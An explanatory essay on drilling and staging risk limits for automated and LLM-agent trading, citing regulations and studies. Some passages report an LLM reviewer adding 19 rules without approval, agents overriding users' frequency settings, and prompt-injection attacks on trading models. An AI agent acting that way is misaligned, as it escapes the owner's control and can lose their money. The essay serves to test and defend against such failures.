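An operator can test a drawdown trigger by falsifying the account data. *TradeTrap* (2025), a study of attacks on LLM traders, used this technique to alter the positions, fills, cash balance and profit figures that an agent received after each action. An operator can do the same with a small program between the broker and the trading system that lowers the reported account value. The false figure has to enter before the drawdown is calculated, because setting the drawdown itself to 10% would leave the calculation untested. For an LLM agent, a useful test sends the loss only to the limit and shows the agent a healthy balance. If trading continues, the limit probably depends on the agent's own view of the account.

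An operator can also produce a drawdown without false data. Alpaca lets customers choose a paper account's starting balance, so an operator can open one with $10,800 and start the program with a stored peak of $12,000. The broker will then correctly report a balance 10% below that peak.

Lowering the threshold is easier, but it can hide a unit error. Suppose the program takes the threshold as a fraction. The operator types 0.01 for the drill, and the trigger fires correctly at 1%. For live trading, the operator types 10, meaning 10%, but the program treats it as 1,000%. At least one drill should therefore use the live setting exactly as the operator will enter it.

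Replaying a crash day tests the limits against a realistic sequence of price gaps and bursts of messages. Running the replay at several times its original speed tests them beyond expected conditions with little extra work, although it distorts any limit that counts orders per minute.

Bad prices come in several forms, and a check that catches one may miss another. A frozen feed may stop sending updates, or it may keep sending the same price with a new timestamp, which defeats a check on the age of the last update. FIA suggests also comparing each price with the previous one and with an average. The operator should try zero, a negative price, and the value "not a number", which software produces when a calculation has no valid result. In most programming languages, any greater-than or less-than comparison with that value is false, so a test for whether the drawdown is above 10% returns false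 and the trigger does not fire.

Duplicate fills corrupt the system's record of what it owns. If a confirmation for 100 shares arrives twice, a program that doesn't check for duplicates records 200, and a later order to sell everything leaves the account short 100 shares. The system should recognize the repeated trade number, or at least stop when its positions disagree with the broker's. RustyBT's example compares the two every five minutes, which is a long time for a fast strategy. Partial fills cause similar trouble. Alpaca's simulator gives one to eligible orders 10% of the time, so an operator who waits for one would need 22 eligible orders for a 90% chance of seeing it.

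Cutting the network connection reveals the most just after the system sends an order, before the reply arrives. When the connection returns, the system should check the first order's status with the broker before sending another. Many exchanges offer to cancel a customer's resting orders when the connection drops. FIA thinks this should be optional, since cancelling can add to risk (the cancelled orders might include a protective sell order). It also notes that brokers typically can't pass such a cancellation through for customers who trade over the broker's own systems, and that these customers would have to phone. Coinbase offers a test environment that returns errors on request. All its replies are fixed in advance, so it can test error handling but not a loss limit.

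An LLM agent also needs a drill for when the model gives no answer or an unreadable one. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran two Claude models as traders in a simulated market and treated any unreadable reply as a decision to do nothing. At least one such reply occurred in 98 of 1,440 sessions with Haiku 5.5 (7%) and 20 of 240 with Sonnet 5.5 (8%), although each session lasted only 12 simulated minutes. Doing nothing is a sensible default when the account has no positions, but if only the agent can close a losing position, the position stays open and the loss can grow. The operator should block the model's replies while a false price falls through the stop level, and check whether the position is still sold.

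A limit can allow a risky order if it measures the wrong quantity. FIA says that a position limit should count orders that haven't filled yet. With a cap of 100 shares, a system that holds 60 and has a resting order for 30 should reject an order for 20 more, because the total could reach 110. A limit that ignored the resting order would count only 80 and allow the new one. Options need a separate test. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes a trade that sells one put option, buys another as protection, and can lose at most $400. If an agent leaves out the protective put, the possible loss rises to $9,900, about 25 times as much. A cap on contracts would allow both trades, because the number of options sold is the same.

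One limit can also prevent another from being tested. RustyBT's $100,000 example has a daily-loss breaker at $5,000 as well as the 10% drawdown breaker. A false loss of $10,000 in one day trips the daily breaker first, so the drill never reaches the drawdown breaker. Three daily losses of $4,000 would reach it. Nandi and colleagues had the same problem with a control that rejected any order that would trade against the agent's own resting order. An alarm for such trades could never go off while the control was on, so the lack of alarms was no evidence of how well the agent behaved. To test the second limit, the operator may have to switch off the first on the paper account.

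### Tests that should leave trading alone

A program that rejected every order would pass nearly all of these drills, so the operator also needs tests in which trading should continue. These include a replay of an ordinary busy day, an order just under the cap, and a drawdown slightly below the trigger.

Nandi and colleagues measured how much overblocking can reduce trading. With all their controls on, Sonnet completed about 15% less trading as a market maker (a trader that offers both to buy and to sell). The controls rejected 89 of its orders, 63 under a rule against quoting at more than two price levels on one side and only 9 under the cap on total order size. Someone who raised the cap to recover the lost trading would have changed the wrong limit.

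A halt should usually still allow orders that reduce risk. NautilusTrader's *Risk* distinguishes a "halted" state, which allows only cancellations, from a "reducing" state, which also allows orders that shrink an open position. FIA accepts that a kill switch may allow risk-reducing orders and says a limit on message rates should never reject a cancellation.

It can be hard to tell whether an order reduces risk, so a drill should include the difficult cases. If the account holds 100 shares, an order to sell 150 closes the position and opens a short position of 50. Two orders to sell 100 shares would each close the position on their own, but if both fill, the account is short 100.

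### A worked drawdown drill

Suppose a paper account holds $2,000 in cash and 100 shares priced at $100 each. Its value of $12,000 is also its peak. At a drawdown of 10% or more, the system should cancel open orders and block purchases, but still allow sales of shares the account holds. The system values the account every five seconds using its own price feed. The operator sets a maximum time to stop of 10 seconds, places a resting order to buy 5 shares at $80, then replaces the price in the system's feed. The broker keeps using the real price.

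| Action | Result required for a pass |
|---|---|
| Send a price of $88.01 for one minute | Account value $10,801, drawdown 9.99%, no halt |
| Send a price of $88.00 | Account value $10,800, drawdown 10%; the broker's record shows the resting order cancelled within 10 seconds |
| Try to buy 1 share | The system rejects the order, and nothing reaches the broker |
| Sell 10 shares | The sale goes through |
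| Try to sell 150 shares | The system rejects the order, because the account holds 90 |
| Restore the $100 price | Drawdown returns to about zero, and the halt continues |
| Kill the program and restart it | The halt continues, and the stored peak is still $12,000 |
| Have a person reset the halt, then buy 1 share | The purchase goes through, and the trigger is still at 10% |

The sale of 10 shares fills at the real price of about $100 while the system's feed still shows $88. The system therefore values the account at $10,920, only 9% below the peak. A program that checks the current drawdown before each order but keeps no lasting record of the halt would start buying again at this point.

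If nothing happens at $88.00, the operator can keep lowering the price to find out why. A halt at $87.99 suggests that the program halts only when the loss exceeds 10%, a difference that hardly matters. A halt at $70, where the account is worth $9,000, suggests that the program measures the loss from an opening deposit of $10,000. If any row fails, the system should not trade real money until somebody has fixed the fault and repeated the whole drill.

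The operator also has to decide whether a reset lowers the peak. After a real 10% loss from a $12,000 peak, the account is worth $10,800. If the peak stays at $12,000, the trigger fires again immediately. If the reset lowers the peak to $10,800, the next halt comes at $9,720, which is 19% below the original peak, and the one after that comes at about 27% below. It's probably wise to fix the number of permitted resets before the first loss.

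An operator who prefers to flatten can run the same drill and require the position to reach zero. On paper, this shows that the system sends the sell orders, but it provides little evidence of the price they would get in a live market. Alpaca's simulator doesn't compare an order with the quantity available, so it can fill a sale that the real market couldn't absorb.

### AllPath, August to October 2026

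*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes in unusual detail what goes wrong when an LLM agent trades on paper. AllPath is a personal trading system that Zhang ran on a broker's paper account. Ordinary code checks prices every 15 to 60 minutes and acts on the rules in each strategy file. Every night a language model, Claude Opus 5, reviews the day and may propose changes to those rules. The review can't place orders, activate strategies or give them more authority. Zhang also ran a second account, a ledger that mirrored real holdings and never sent an order.

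For the first two and a half weeks, every change from the nightly review needed Zhang's approval. The model proposed six changes, and Zhang approved four and vetoed two. His decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend. Both vetoed proposals would have added purchases near the market price after shares had risen. They passed every check in the code, but Zhang thought semiconductor shares were in a cycle and preferred to wait for lower prices. A drill would not have settled that disagreement, because nothing had malfunctioned.

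For the next five weeks, changes from the nightly review took effect automatically if they passed the code checks. The system applied 56 of them, each within about two minutes, and the checks rejected none. Changes proposed through the chat window still needed approval, and Zhang used that channel to undo some of the automatic ones. The model had added 19 rules without approval, and Zhang later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. Four of the 11 were the same rule, which the model had added to four strategies on one night. Zhang notes that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong.

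The automatic changes make it harder to rehearse every limit, because a stop that passed its drill on Monday could have a different level on Tuesday. Of the 56 revisions, 49 edited existing rules, and nine of those edits moved the price at which a rule would sell. Rehearsing every limit in a system like this would require software that repeats the relevant drill after each revision.

Several of AllPath's faults are of the kind that drills are good at finding:

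- All four live strategies sat in "draft" status for days. The system didn't monitor drafts, so their stop-losses were never armed, yet every page displayed them normally. Zhang eventually noticed. A false price below any of the stops would have exposed the problem on the first day.
- A strategy for Nvidia shares limited purchases with the condition that the position's weight be below 12. The author of the rule meant 12%, but the system stored weights as fractions, so a position that filled the whole account had a weight of 1 and still passed. The model found this error in a nightly review, and Zhang approved the correction.
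- The broker answered some option orders with a message that indicated success but contained no order number. AllPath logged them as submitted. Five rules that could fire only once had now fired, for orders that didn't exist. Zhang found this by reading the journal, and a comparison with the broker's own order list would also have revealed it.
- A missing piece of outside software stopped the system from closing options for two and a half hours. It logged 18 failed attempts, while the related shares had already gone. A drill that flattens a mixed position with one connection cut would reproduce this.

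Finding these faults on paper put no real money at risk, and Zhang notes that a backtest would have shown none of the ones that surfaced in operation. But running the system on paper was a slow way to find them. Of the 20 defects and incidents Zhang catalogued, six surfaced during operation and one was a design decision. An independent reviewer, instructed to attack each code change, had found the other 13 earlier. Deliberate attempts to break the software found about twice as many problems as seven and a half weeks of use, though the two groups aren't strictly comparable because the reviewer had the first chance to find the faults.

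AllPath's drawdown breaker never tripped, and Zhang calls it "untested by events". If the account fell too far from its peak, the breaker would again require human approval for the nightly changes until a person reset it, but trading would continue. A test with a false account value could have tripped it on any evening of the five weeks.

Zhang acknowledges that the study covers only one system at one broker. Its first author was also the operator whose decisions it analyzes, and explained the reasons for the vetoes from memory. The two periods were consecutive and in different markets, so Zhang doesn't claim that either way of handling changes is safer. Of the 56 automatic revisions, 24 applied to the ledger that sends no orders. Only 12 stock orders went through human approval, and a person with real money at stake might have examined them more carefully or overridden the system more often.

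## The case for small, staged live trading

Supporters of staged live trading agree that an operator should start on paper. But they doubt that any number of paper drills can justify giving a system a large account, because some faults appear only in live trading. The live system uses a different login, the broker applies rules to real money that its simulator may leave out, and real buyers and sellers determine whether an order fills. Supporters would look for these faults by placing real orders with an amount the operator can afford to lose, then raise that amount in steps.

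Knight Capital's 2012 loss is a good example of why small, staged live trading is useful. A simulator would probably have missed the fault in one of its eight live servers, and when Knight launched the new code, it started trading on all eight at once. If it had begun with a few small orders, each sent to a random server, the chance of at least one of n orders reaching the faulty server would have been 1 − (7/8)^n, or 74% for ten orders and 93% for twenty. Sending one order to each server would have guaranteed reaching the faulty one. Staff who expected eight small trades and saw thousands would probably have noticed within seconds.

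### What a real order tests

A drill on the live account tests the login that the system will use. An operator might practice revoking access by disabling the paper login, and later discover that a second server holds a copy of the live login and keeps trading. The live login may also have permissions that the paper login lacked, such as withdrawing money.

Brokers can reject real orders for reasons that never came up in paper trading, such as when the money from an earlier sale hasn't settled. A program that immediately resends each rejected order could send hundreds in a minute, and a cap that counts only accepted orders won't stop it.

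Under margin rules, which govern borrowing from the broker, the broker may sell some of an account's holdings without asking if the account falls below the required level. The trading system then owns less than its own records show, and it should halt. A paper account that doesn't imitate these forced sales can't show whether the system does so.

### A worked example with amounts

Suppose an operator eventually wants to give a system $20,000 to trade shares, without borrowing. The system sends at most ten orders a day. The operator could use these steps:

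| Step | Real money within reach | Largest order | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | None | Simulated | Every stop condition fires where it should on recorded volatile days |
| Paper | None | Simulated | Every drill passes, according to the broker's record |
| Shadow | None | None sent | 20 trading days without a decision the operator can't explain |
| Approval of each order | $1,000 | $100 | 100 proposed orders without an error |
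| Small isolated account | $1,000 | $100 | 300 orders without an unexplained one, and every limit has fired in a live drill |
| Larger caps | $5,000 | $500 | The same again |
| Full amount | $20,000 | $2,000 | – |

In the shadow step, the system reads the live account through a login that can't trade and records the orders it would have sent. It therefore has to handle things that a paper account may lack, such as dividends, deposits and shares the owner bought by hand.

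During the approval step, the operator should record why they reject an order. An order for the wrong stock is an error and restarts the count, but an order the operator dislikes, like the purchases Zhang vetoed in AllPath, provides little evidence about whether the system works.

Live drills in the small account can be cheap. The operator can lower the order cap to $20 and submit a $25 order, or set the drawdown trigger to 1% so that a $10 loss trips it. They can also disable the live login while a small order is waiting to fill, and time what follows.

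Profit is not a condition for moving to the next step, because a system with broken limits can make money for months. The count of 300 comes from the rule of three, which gives a 95% upper bound of 1% on the rate of unexplained orders if none appear in 300. A system that makes one unexplained order in 1,000 will still pass about three times in four, and at ten orders a day it would then make one about every five months in the full account. The sequence takes at least 90 trading days from the shadow step onward, or a little over four months.

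Moving up a stage changes the order path because someone has to enter the new caps. That person may type $5,000 instead of $500, so the operator should test each cap again at its new setting.

### Events that force a step back

The operator should decide in advance what costs the system its current step, since it's easy to excuse a fault in a system that is making money. These rules would suit the example:

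- **A missed halt** returns the system to paper. It stays there until someone has repaired the fault and repeated every drill, because a limit that failed once casts doubt on the tests that it passed.
- **An unexplained order** halts trading immediately. Once somebody finds the cause, the system resumes with approval of each order. If nobody finds it, the system doesn't resume.
- **A changed model** returns an LLM agent to the shadow step, even if the provider describes the new version as an improvement.

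Whenever a system steps back, its count should return to zero. There should also be a limit on the number of attempts. A system that makes one unexplained order in 100 has a 5% chance of passing the 300-order test each time, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts if nobody fixes anything in between.

The FCA's *Algorithmic Trading Compliance in Wholesale Markets* (2018) found that British firms had difficulty showing what amounted to a material change in an algorithm. The regulator praised firms that had written detailed criteria and trained their staff to apply them, and criticized firms that judged each case ad hoc. An operator of an LLM agent would need to decide whether an edited prompt, a new tool or a cleared memory counts as a material change. It's probably safest to count all three, and to use a fixed version of the model if the provider offers one.

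### How one broker stages authority

Interactive Brokers now uses a much shorter sequence. On 21 October 2026, it announced that eligible customers could let an outside AI model submit orders without the customer approving each one. According to its *AI That Understands Your Portfolio*, the customer must first make at least ten trades of $100 or more over two weeks, approving every order. The AI can then trade alone within a separately funded part of the account, and the customer can revoke its access at any time.

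Ten trades are weak evidence, because even if the AI made no mistakes in them, the upper bound on its error rate would be 26%. The published condition counts completed trades, so a customer could apparently qualify after rejecting dozens of bad proposals, and no safety limit has to be triggered. Interactive Brokers also plans to offer an eligibility test as an alternative to the trades, but that test would presumably examine the customer rather than the AI.

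Brokers also have a financial reason to set easy conditions. In The Daily Upside's *Robinhood’s New AI Trader Is Raising Red Flags for Advisors*, Matt Chancey, founder of Tax Alpha Companies, notes that Robinhood makes money when it executes trades, so it could earn more if customers didn't have to act for each trade. Operators should therefore treat a broker's conditions as a minimum.

### How funding limits the loss

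An account that only buys shares with its own cash can lose no more than its balance. At the small-account step this is $1,000, even if the order cap, the drawdown trigger and the revocation path all fail. Staging appeals to many people because this limit depends on how much money is in the account, not on software that stops trades.

With borrowing, the operator can lose more than the money put in. If the system borrows another $1,000 and buys $2,000 of shares, a 60% fall overnight leaves shares worth $800 and a debt of $1,000. The operator loses the original $1,000 and still owes $200.

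Short selling (selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less) can be worse, because there's no limit to how far a price can rise. Suppose the system sells 20 shares short at $50, and a takeover offer lifts the price to $120 before the market opens. Buying the shares back costs $2,400, so the loss is $1,400. A drawdown trigger can't prevent this, because the shares never traded at the prices in between. Selling options without holding the underlying shares carries a similar risk.

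Interactive Brokers seems to have taken this into account. Its *AI-Powered Portfolio Analysis & Trading Tools* restricts autonomous trading to individual accounts without margin, and a separate partition limits the cash, products and authority available to the AI. One of the company's sample instructions is to sell covered calls, which are options that give somebody else the right to buy shares the customer already owns. If the share price rises sharply, the customer misses the gain but doesn't owe more than the account holds.

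The most a bot can lose also rises and falls with its balance. In February 2026, the bot Lobstar Wilde mistakenly sent all its money to a stranger when, according to the bot, it held about five times its starting amount. The amount at risk had grown within days, apparently without anyone deciding that the bot had earned more authority. An operator can prevent this by withdrawing the surplus whenever the balance exceeds the amount set for the current stage.

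An ordinary order cap would not have helped Lobstar Wilde, because it limits trades and a tip is a transfer. The bot had live authority over transfers, with no effective cap on their size. Finder points out that the usual precautions would not have prevented the error, but the bot's creator could have limited the loss to $100 by keeping only that much in the wallet used for tips and the rest where the bot could not access it.

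An operator should also set a loss limit for all the stages combined. A system that empties the $1,000 account, is repaired, and then empties the $5,000 account has cost $6,000, even though neither loss exceeded the limit for its stage.

### How much staging saves

How much staging saves depends on how often the fault occurs. Suppose a fault has the same chance q of occurring on every order and empties the account the first time it occurs. The system sends 200 orders with $1,000 in the account, then 200 with $5,000, and trades with $20,000 from then on. The expected loss is the sum of each amount multiplied by the chance that the fault first occurs at that stage.

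With q = 1/200, the chances are 63% for the first step, 23% for the second and 13% for the last. The expected loss is about $4,500, compared with $20,000 for an operator who starts with the full amount.

With q = 1/10,000, the fault has a 96% chance of first appearing in the full account. The expected loss is about $19,300, almost as much as it would be without the 400 small orders.

Small live trading is therefore a good way to find faults that show up in ordinary use, such as a wrong login or a misread confirmation, but a poor way to find rare ones. The model overstates the chance of finding rare faults because it uses the same fault rate for small and large orders. Sending $100 orders doesn't show what happens when the system tries to sell $2,000 of a thinly traded stock. People who stage their live trading still need drills for the rare faults, and the smaller account makes those drills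 affordable.

### How European law combines testing and staging

Since January 2018, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, known as RTS 6, has required investment firms that trade by algorithm to test in simulation and then start live trading under limits. Britain kept it after leaving the EU, and the British version was still in force in June 2026. An October 2025 update revised the article on annual reviews but left the testing articles unchanged. The rules don't apply to retail customers, but a retail operator can follow the same sequence.

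A firm first tests its algorithm in an environment separate from the one it trades in. These tests must show that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, that it keeps working in stressed markets, and that staff can switch it off. Conformance tests then check that it communicates properly with the exchange's system and processes the exchange's data correctly. The firm has to repeat these tests before it materially updates the algorithm, or when the exchange materially changes its system.

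Next, a person chosen by senior management must authorize the launch. Article 8 requires the firm to set limits beforehand on the number of instruments, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions, and the number of exchanges. The European Commission says in the preamble that these limits should be "cautious" and that the firm should watch a new algorithm more closely than usual, even if the algorithm has already traded successfully on another exchange.

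Once the algorithm is live, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, an ability the regulation calls "kill functionality". This is a halt as defined earlier, which leaves existing positions open, so Article 14 separately requires a plan for managing them. The firm must also keep a record of every material software change, including who made it and who approved it.

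Every year the firm reviews its algorithms and controls, and the risk management staff write a report that senior management must approve. The review includes stress tests at twice the highest message count and trading volume of the previous six months. This works well for an established firm, but the test is too weak for one that has just started small. A firm that has never handled more than 50 messages in a day would test at only 100, while Knight's router sent about 1,500 orders a second. Such a firm should base its stress test on what the software could send in a malfunction.

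RTS 6 partly supports both views. It doesn't let firms replace simulation with live trading, but it also doesn't treat a successful simulation as a reason to start at full size. Article 8 leaves the firm to decide how low the first limits should be, when to raise them, and what should make it lower them again. Article 15 says that a firm's market and credit risk limits should reflect how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside vendors. For a beginner using another company's LLM, both factors would suggest low limits.

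The FCA's 2018 review, which describes practice before these rules took effect, found that some firms lacked documents showing they had a suitable testing process. Better firms kept an inventory of every control on each algorithm, including its kill functionality. A retail operator could keep this inventory on a single page and also use it as a list of drills.

### Live tests and other traders

One objection to live testing is that it also puts other people's money at risk. Merrill Lynch's errors moved prices sharply, and the people who traded at those prices hadn't agreed to be part of an experiment. RTS 6 addresses this by requiring stress tests that don't affect live trading. An operator should likewise use simulation for any test that could produce a flood of orders, and use the live account only for tests that would be harmless if the limit failed.

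A $100 order in a large company's shares has practically no effect on anyone else. But capping each order at $100 doesn't limit the number of orders, so the account also needs a cap on orders per minute, enforced separately from the trading program.

Small accounts can also have a large effect together. Robinhood had roughly 150,000 agent accounts in September. If each bought $100 of the same stock, they would buy $15 million of it in total. No operator could see this from a single account. The FCA asks firms to consider the combined impact of their algorithms on the market, and a broker is better placed to do this than its customers.

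Testing a cancellation also raises a legal question, because American futures law prohibits spoofing, which is placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it fills. Prosecutors are unlikely to care about one tiny order far from the market price, but a script that places and cancels orders all day could look like manipulation. It is safest to use small orders that the operator would be content to have filled.

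Exchanges also offer test symbols, such as Nasdaq's ZVZZT, that represent no real company. A firm can send orders for them through the live system without affecting a real stock. But retail brokers may not give customers access to them, and they don't show how an order would fill in a real market.

### Withholding the last step

Some people would always require a person to approve each order from an AI system. Interactive Brokers originally did this with its AI connection, telling customers that trade instructions "never become orders automatically". After about five months, it began letting customers sign up for autonomous trading, but the rule still applies to those who don't. PrimeXBT, which offers leveraged contracts, requires the trader to confirm every order that an AI assistant prepares and doesn't let the assistant withdraw money. Always requiring approval makes more sense there than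 in a cash account, because a trader using leverage may lose more than the deposit.

Human approval is a small burden if the strategy is slow. Chancey argues that execution speed has never been the constraint on professional portfolio management, and an investor who rebalances once a month can easily read a few orders. The European rules also treat human involvement as a protection, exempting algorithms from the testing requirements if people carry out the resulting trades by non-automated means. Clicking "approve" on an order that the software then sends probably doesn't qualify for the exemption.

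But this protection depends on the reviewer's attention. If one order in 100 is wrong and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of those, one wrong order still gets through for every 1,000 submitted. A reviewer who has approved 200 good orders in a row may catch fewer, and Citigroup's trader dismissed a long list of warnings with one click. Approval can also come too late. Zhang's median decision in AllPath took 8.8 hours, which might not matter for a purchase but could be disastrous for a sale meant to stop a loss. A sensible compromise is to require approval for orders that add risk and let the system reduce risk by itself.

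In October 2026, several large American banks and brokers restricted outside agents. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* reports that JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said on an earnings call that letting in any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan". Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, told analysts, "We are blocking unauthorized agents who try to log in on behalf of clients" (Pan, 2026, *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk*). Digital Trends' *US banks want to block AI agents from moving your money* reports that Wurster told Bloomberg that neither Schwab nor the client could control such an agent, and asked who would be liable if something went wrong.

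These statements concern agents that log in with a customer's password and agents that move money, so they are narrower than a rule that a person must approve every trade. EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial Schwab is also running, in which traders connect one AI model through a channel that Schwab controls.

Password logins make staging difficult. The National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) explains that an agent using the customer's password has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did. An operator can't limit such an agent to $1,000 at first, because it can reach the whole account.

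The customer may also have to bear the loss. Under JPMorgan's terms from January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorizes everything it does. Wells Fargo still permits agents, but its terms from 24 November 2026 also treat all of an agent's transactions as authorized by the customer.

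## The case for limits outside the trading system's reach

An AI agent that logs in with its owner's password can usually change any limit that its owner can change. Supporters of external limits think this matters more than how well the agent behaved in tests. They would put every important limit where the trading system cannot change it or negotiate an exception, such as at the broker or in a separate program that holds the only broker login.

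The best argument for this view is that a test covers only a sample of an agent's behavior. An agent that has sent 300 orders without an error could still have an error rate of 1 in 100, and order 301 could be large enough to empty the account. A separate program that rejects every order above $100 will reject that one too, whatever led the agent to send it. An engineer can also read such a program from beginning to end, which nobody can do with a large language model. If the provider changes the model, the program's drill results still hold, because the program does not depend on the model.

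The case is stronger for trading systems that use language models, because an attacker can manipulate them through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the model will read, such as a news article. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites tests in which hidden instructions worked in 10.7% of cases against Claude Opus 4.6 and 29.6% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tests did not involve trading, and newer models have come out since. Even at the lower rate, an attacker would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, if the attempts were independent. A separate program that caps orders is not exposed to instructions hidden in the news, because it doesn't read the news.

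### The American market access rule

American regulators reached a similar conclusion about ordinary trading software in 2010. Some brokers were letting customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, taking the customers' word that they had their own controls. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which ended this practice.

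The SEC gave the example of a faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC therefore wanted automatic checks that block a bad order before it reaches the exchange.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lists what the broker's controls must be reasonably designed to stop:

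- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a preset credit or capital threshold
- orders with an unreasonable price or size, judged one at a time or over a short period
- orders that look like duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade
- orders that break any other rule that applies before entry, such as a trading halt

The SEC wants brokers to count unfilled orders, as FIA recommends for position limits. Some firms asked to count only completed trades, but the SEC refused because a fast system can build up a large exposure before the fills come back. A broker may divide a customer's threshold among exchanges. If it divides $1 million evenly among five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the broker can't move unused room from one to another. An operator whose agent trades through two brokers has to divide an overall limit in the same way, since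 neither broker sees the orders sent to the other.

The rule puts these controls under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Customers can add tighter limits, but the broker can't rely on technology that a customer designed, built or maintains. Otherwise, the SEC argued, customers would be developing the tools to "police themselves". The broker is also legally responsible for all trading under its identifier, so it has a reason to keep the limits working. It may buy its controls from an independent vendor as long as only the broker can adjust them. It must check that they work and can't just rely on the vendor's assurances, even if the vendor is an exchange.

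Firms objected that customers' technology could be just as good, and one warned that the delay from independent checks "could destroy the business model" of some trading arrangements. A few extra milliseconds for a risk check would hardly matter for LLM agents. Wang and Saxena timed TradingAgents, which they call the most widely used academic design, and found that its fastest configuration took more than 240 seconds to reach a decision.

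The rule gives retail customers limited protection. Its financial thresholds limit the broker's exposure, and a customer who loses a $10,000 deposit costs the broker nothing. An agent could therefore empty a cash account without crossing a credit threshold. The rule also applies only to securities, so it is little help to someone whose agent trades cryptocurrency. Brokers must review their controls at least once a year, and the chief executive must certify them, but the rule's text doesn't require anyone to trigger a limit to test it. Knight Capital was already subject to the rule when its router failed in 2012.

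### What published LLM trading designs contain

Wang and Saxena started with 127 papers and rated the 15 that described a trading agent in enough detail. Two people separately scored each design against a checklist and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings.

To get full marks for reacting to a market shock, a paper had to describe a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. None of the 15 did, and 12 got no credit. Full marks for containing losses required a numerical limit and software that enforces it without approval from the model or a person. No design met this standard either, although six got partial credit. TradingAgents, for example, has a team of risk managers that can override a dangerous trade, but the managers are language models that decide by exchanging messages.

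A low rating means only that the paper doesn't describe a control, so Wang and Saxena also examined the code of the seven designs with an official release. None enforces a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the model. The "stop-loss" in TradingAgents is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the main program never runs it. QuantAgent's code lacks the risk agent and stop-loss described in its paper.

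An AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did much of this audit. It could see the ratings of the papers, which may have influenced its answers, but its three separate runs agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. An automatic search of the code, which didn't use the model, found no code in any release that sends an order to a broker.

The missing limits are less alarming because the code has no way to place orders, and a program that only prints decisions or runs backtests can't lose money. Wang and Saxena say the designs fall below the standard already set for other trading algorithms. That seems a little harsh, since the market access rule binds brokers, not people who publish research code. The danger begins when somebody connects the code to a brokerage account and assumes it includes the risk manager described in the paper. Some people have probably tried this with TradingAgents, which more than 100,000 people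 have starred on the code-sharing site GitHub.

### Two fleets of trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that did have an order path. The paper is not an independent evaluation, because it comes from DX Research Group, which built and operates both systems it covers. However, many of its findings are unflattering, and it retracts three of the group's earlier claims.

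The first system, DX Terminal Pro, ran for 21 days in February and March 2026. Users put real cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, and an agent in each account traded 12 memecoins (tokens that people buy mostly to speculate). The second, DXAP, opened in June, and the record covers it up to mid-August. Its users created between 500 and 599 agents, of which about 100 were active at any time. These agents traded perpetual futures, which are leveraged contracts with no expiry date. Most traded at live prices in paper accounts of $10,000, and six users traded real money.

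Users of both systems set five sliders, including one for risk tolerance, and could also write a strategy in plain English. In DXAP, each step up the five-level risk slider was associated with 0.425 more leverage, or about 1.7 more from bottom to top. Market conditions had almost no effect on leverage, and the median was 5 in both calm and volatile markets. Specific written instructions did have an effect, and when a user named a level of leverage, the agent usually stayed close to it.

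Making agents think about the danger did not help. DX Research Group required the model to calculate, before opening a position, how far the price could move before the exchange would forcibly close it, which is called liquidation. But agents stated this distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, and they chose the same position sizes as when they didn't state it. Positions with a stated distance ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the others. Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, because Barton and colleagues think agents tended to state it when they already planned an aggressive trade.

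A fixed exit would have done much more. This is a pair of orders, attached when a position opens, that closes it after a 2% loss or a 4% gain. Barton and colleagues estimate that it would have improved results by 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57. An improvement of 39 basis points is $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

About 60% of the improvement comes from the 205 positions, out of 6,400 closed, that ended in liquidation. The fixed exit would have saved an average of 717 basis points on each of these, or 23 basis points when spread over all positions (717 × 205 ÷ 6,400). The estimate relies largely on simulated fills without slippage, so the gain with real money could be smaller. Even the best of the 16 exit rules the group compared left a small average loss, so a stop can reduce a bad strategy's losses without making it profitable.

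The two systems also differed in whether a slider acted as a limit. At the lowest activity setting in DX Terminal Pro, agents with insistent written instructions traded on 3.95% of their turns, compared with 1.51% for others, so the slider limited their trading but didn't fully control it. DXAP had the same five sliders, but written instructions routinely overrode the trading-frequency slider. A user couldn't have told the difference from the settings page. To test this on a paper account, the user could move the slider to its lowest setting, write "trade as often as possible", and count the orders.

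### External limits can fail too

In one 48-hour period, 24 of 35 new DXAP positions had no protective order, even though these orders were outside the model, as supporters of external limits recommend. The system opened a position first and then requested the protective order separately. An error involving a quota on such orders made the second request fail, and the system could not retry it.

An operator can test for this by using up the quota on a paper account, opening a position, and checking whether the position stays open without its stop. The test works only if the paper account has the same quota as the live one. Barton and colleagues recommend a single request that either opens the position with its protection or does nothing. If the broker doesn't offer one, a separate program can compare open positions with protective orders every few seconds and halt trading when a protective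 order is missing. The program should read the broker's own list of positions and orders, because 14.9% of tool calls in one of the group's tests failed even though the connection had reported success.

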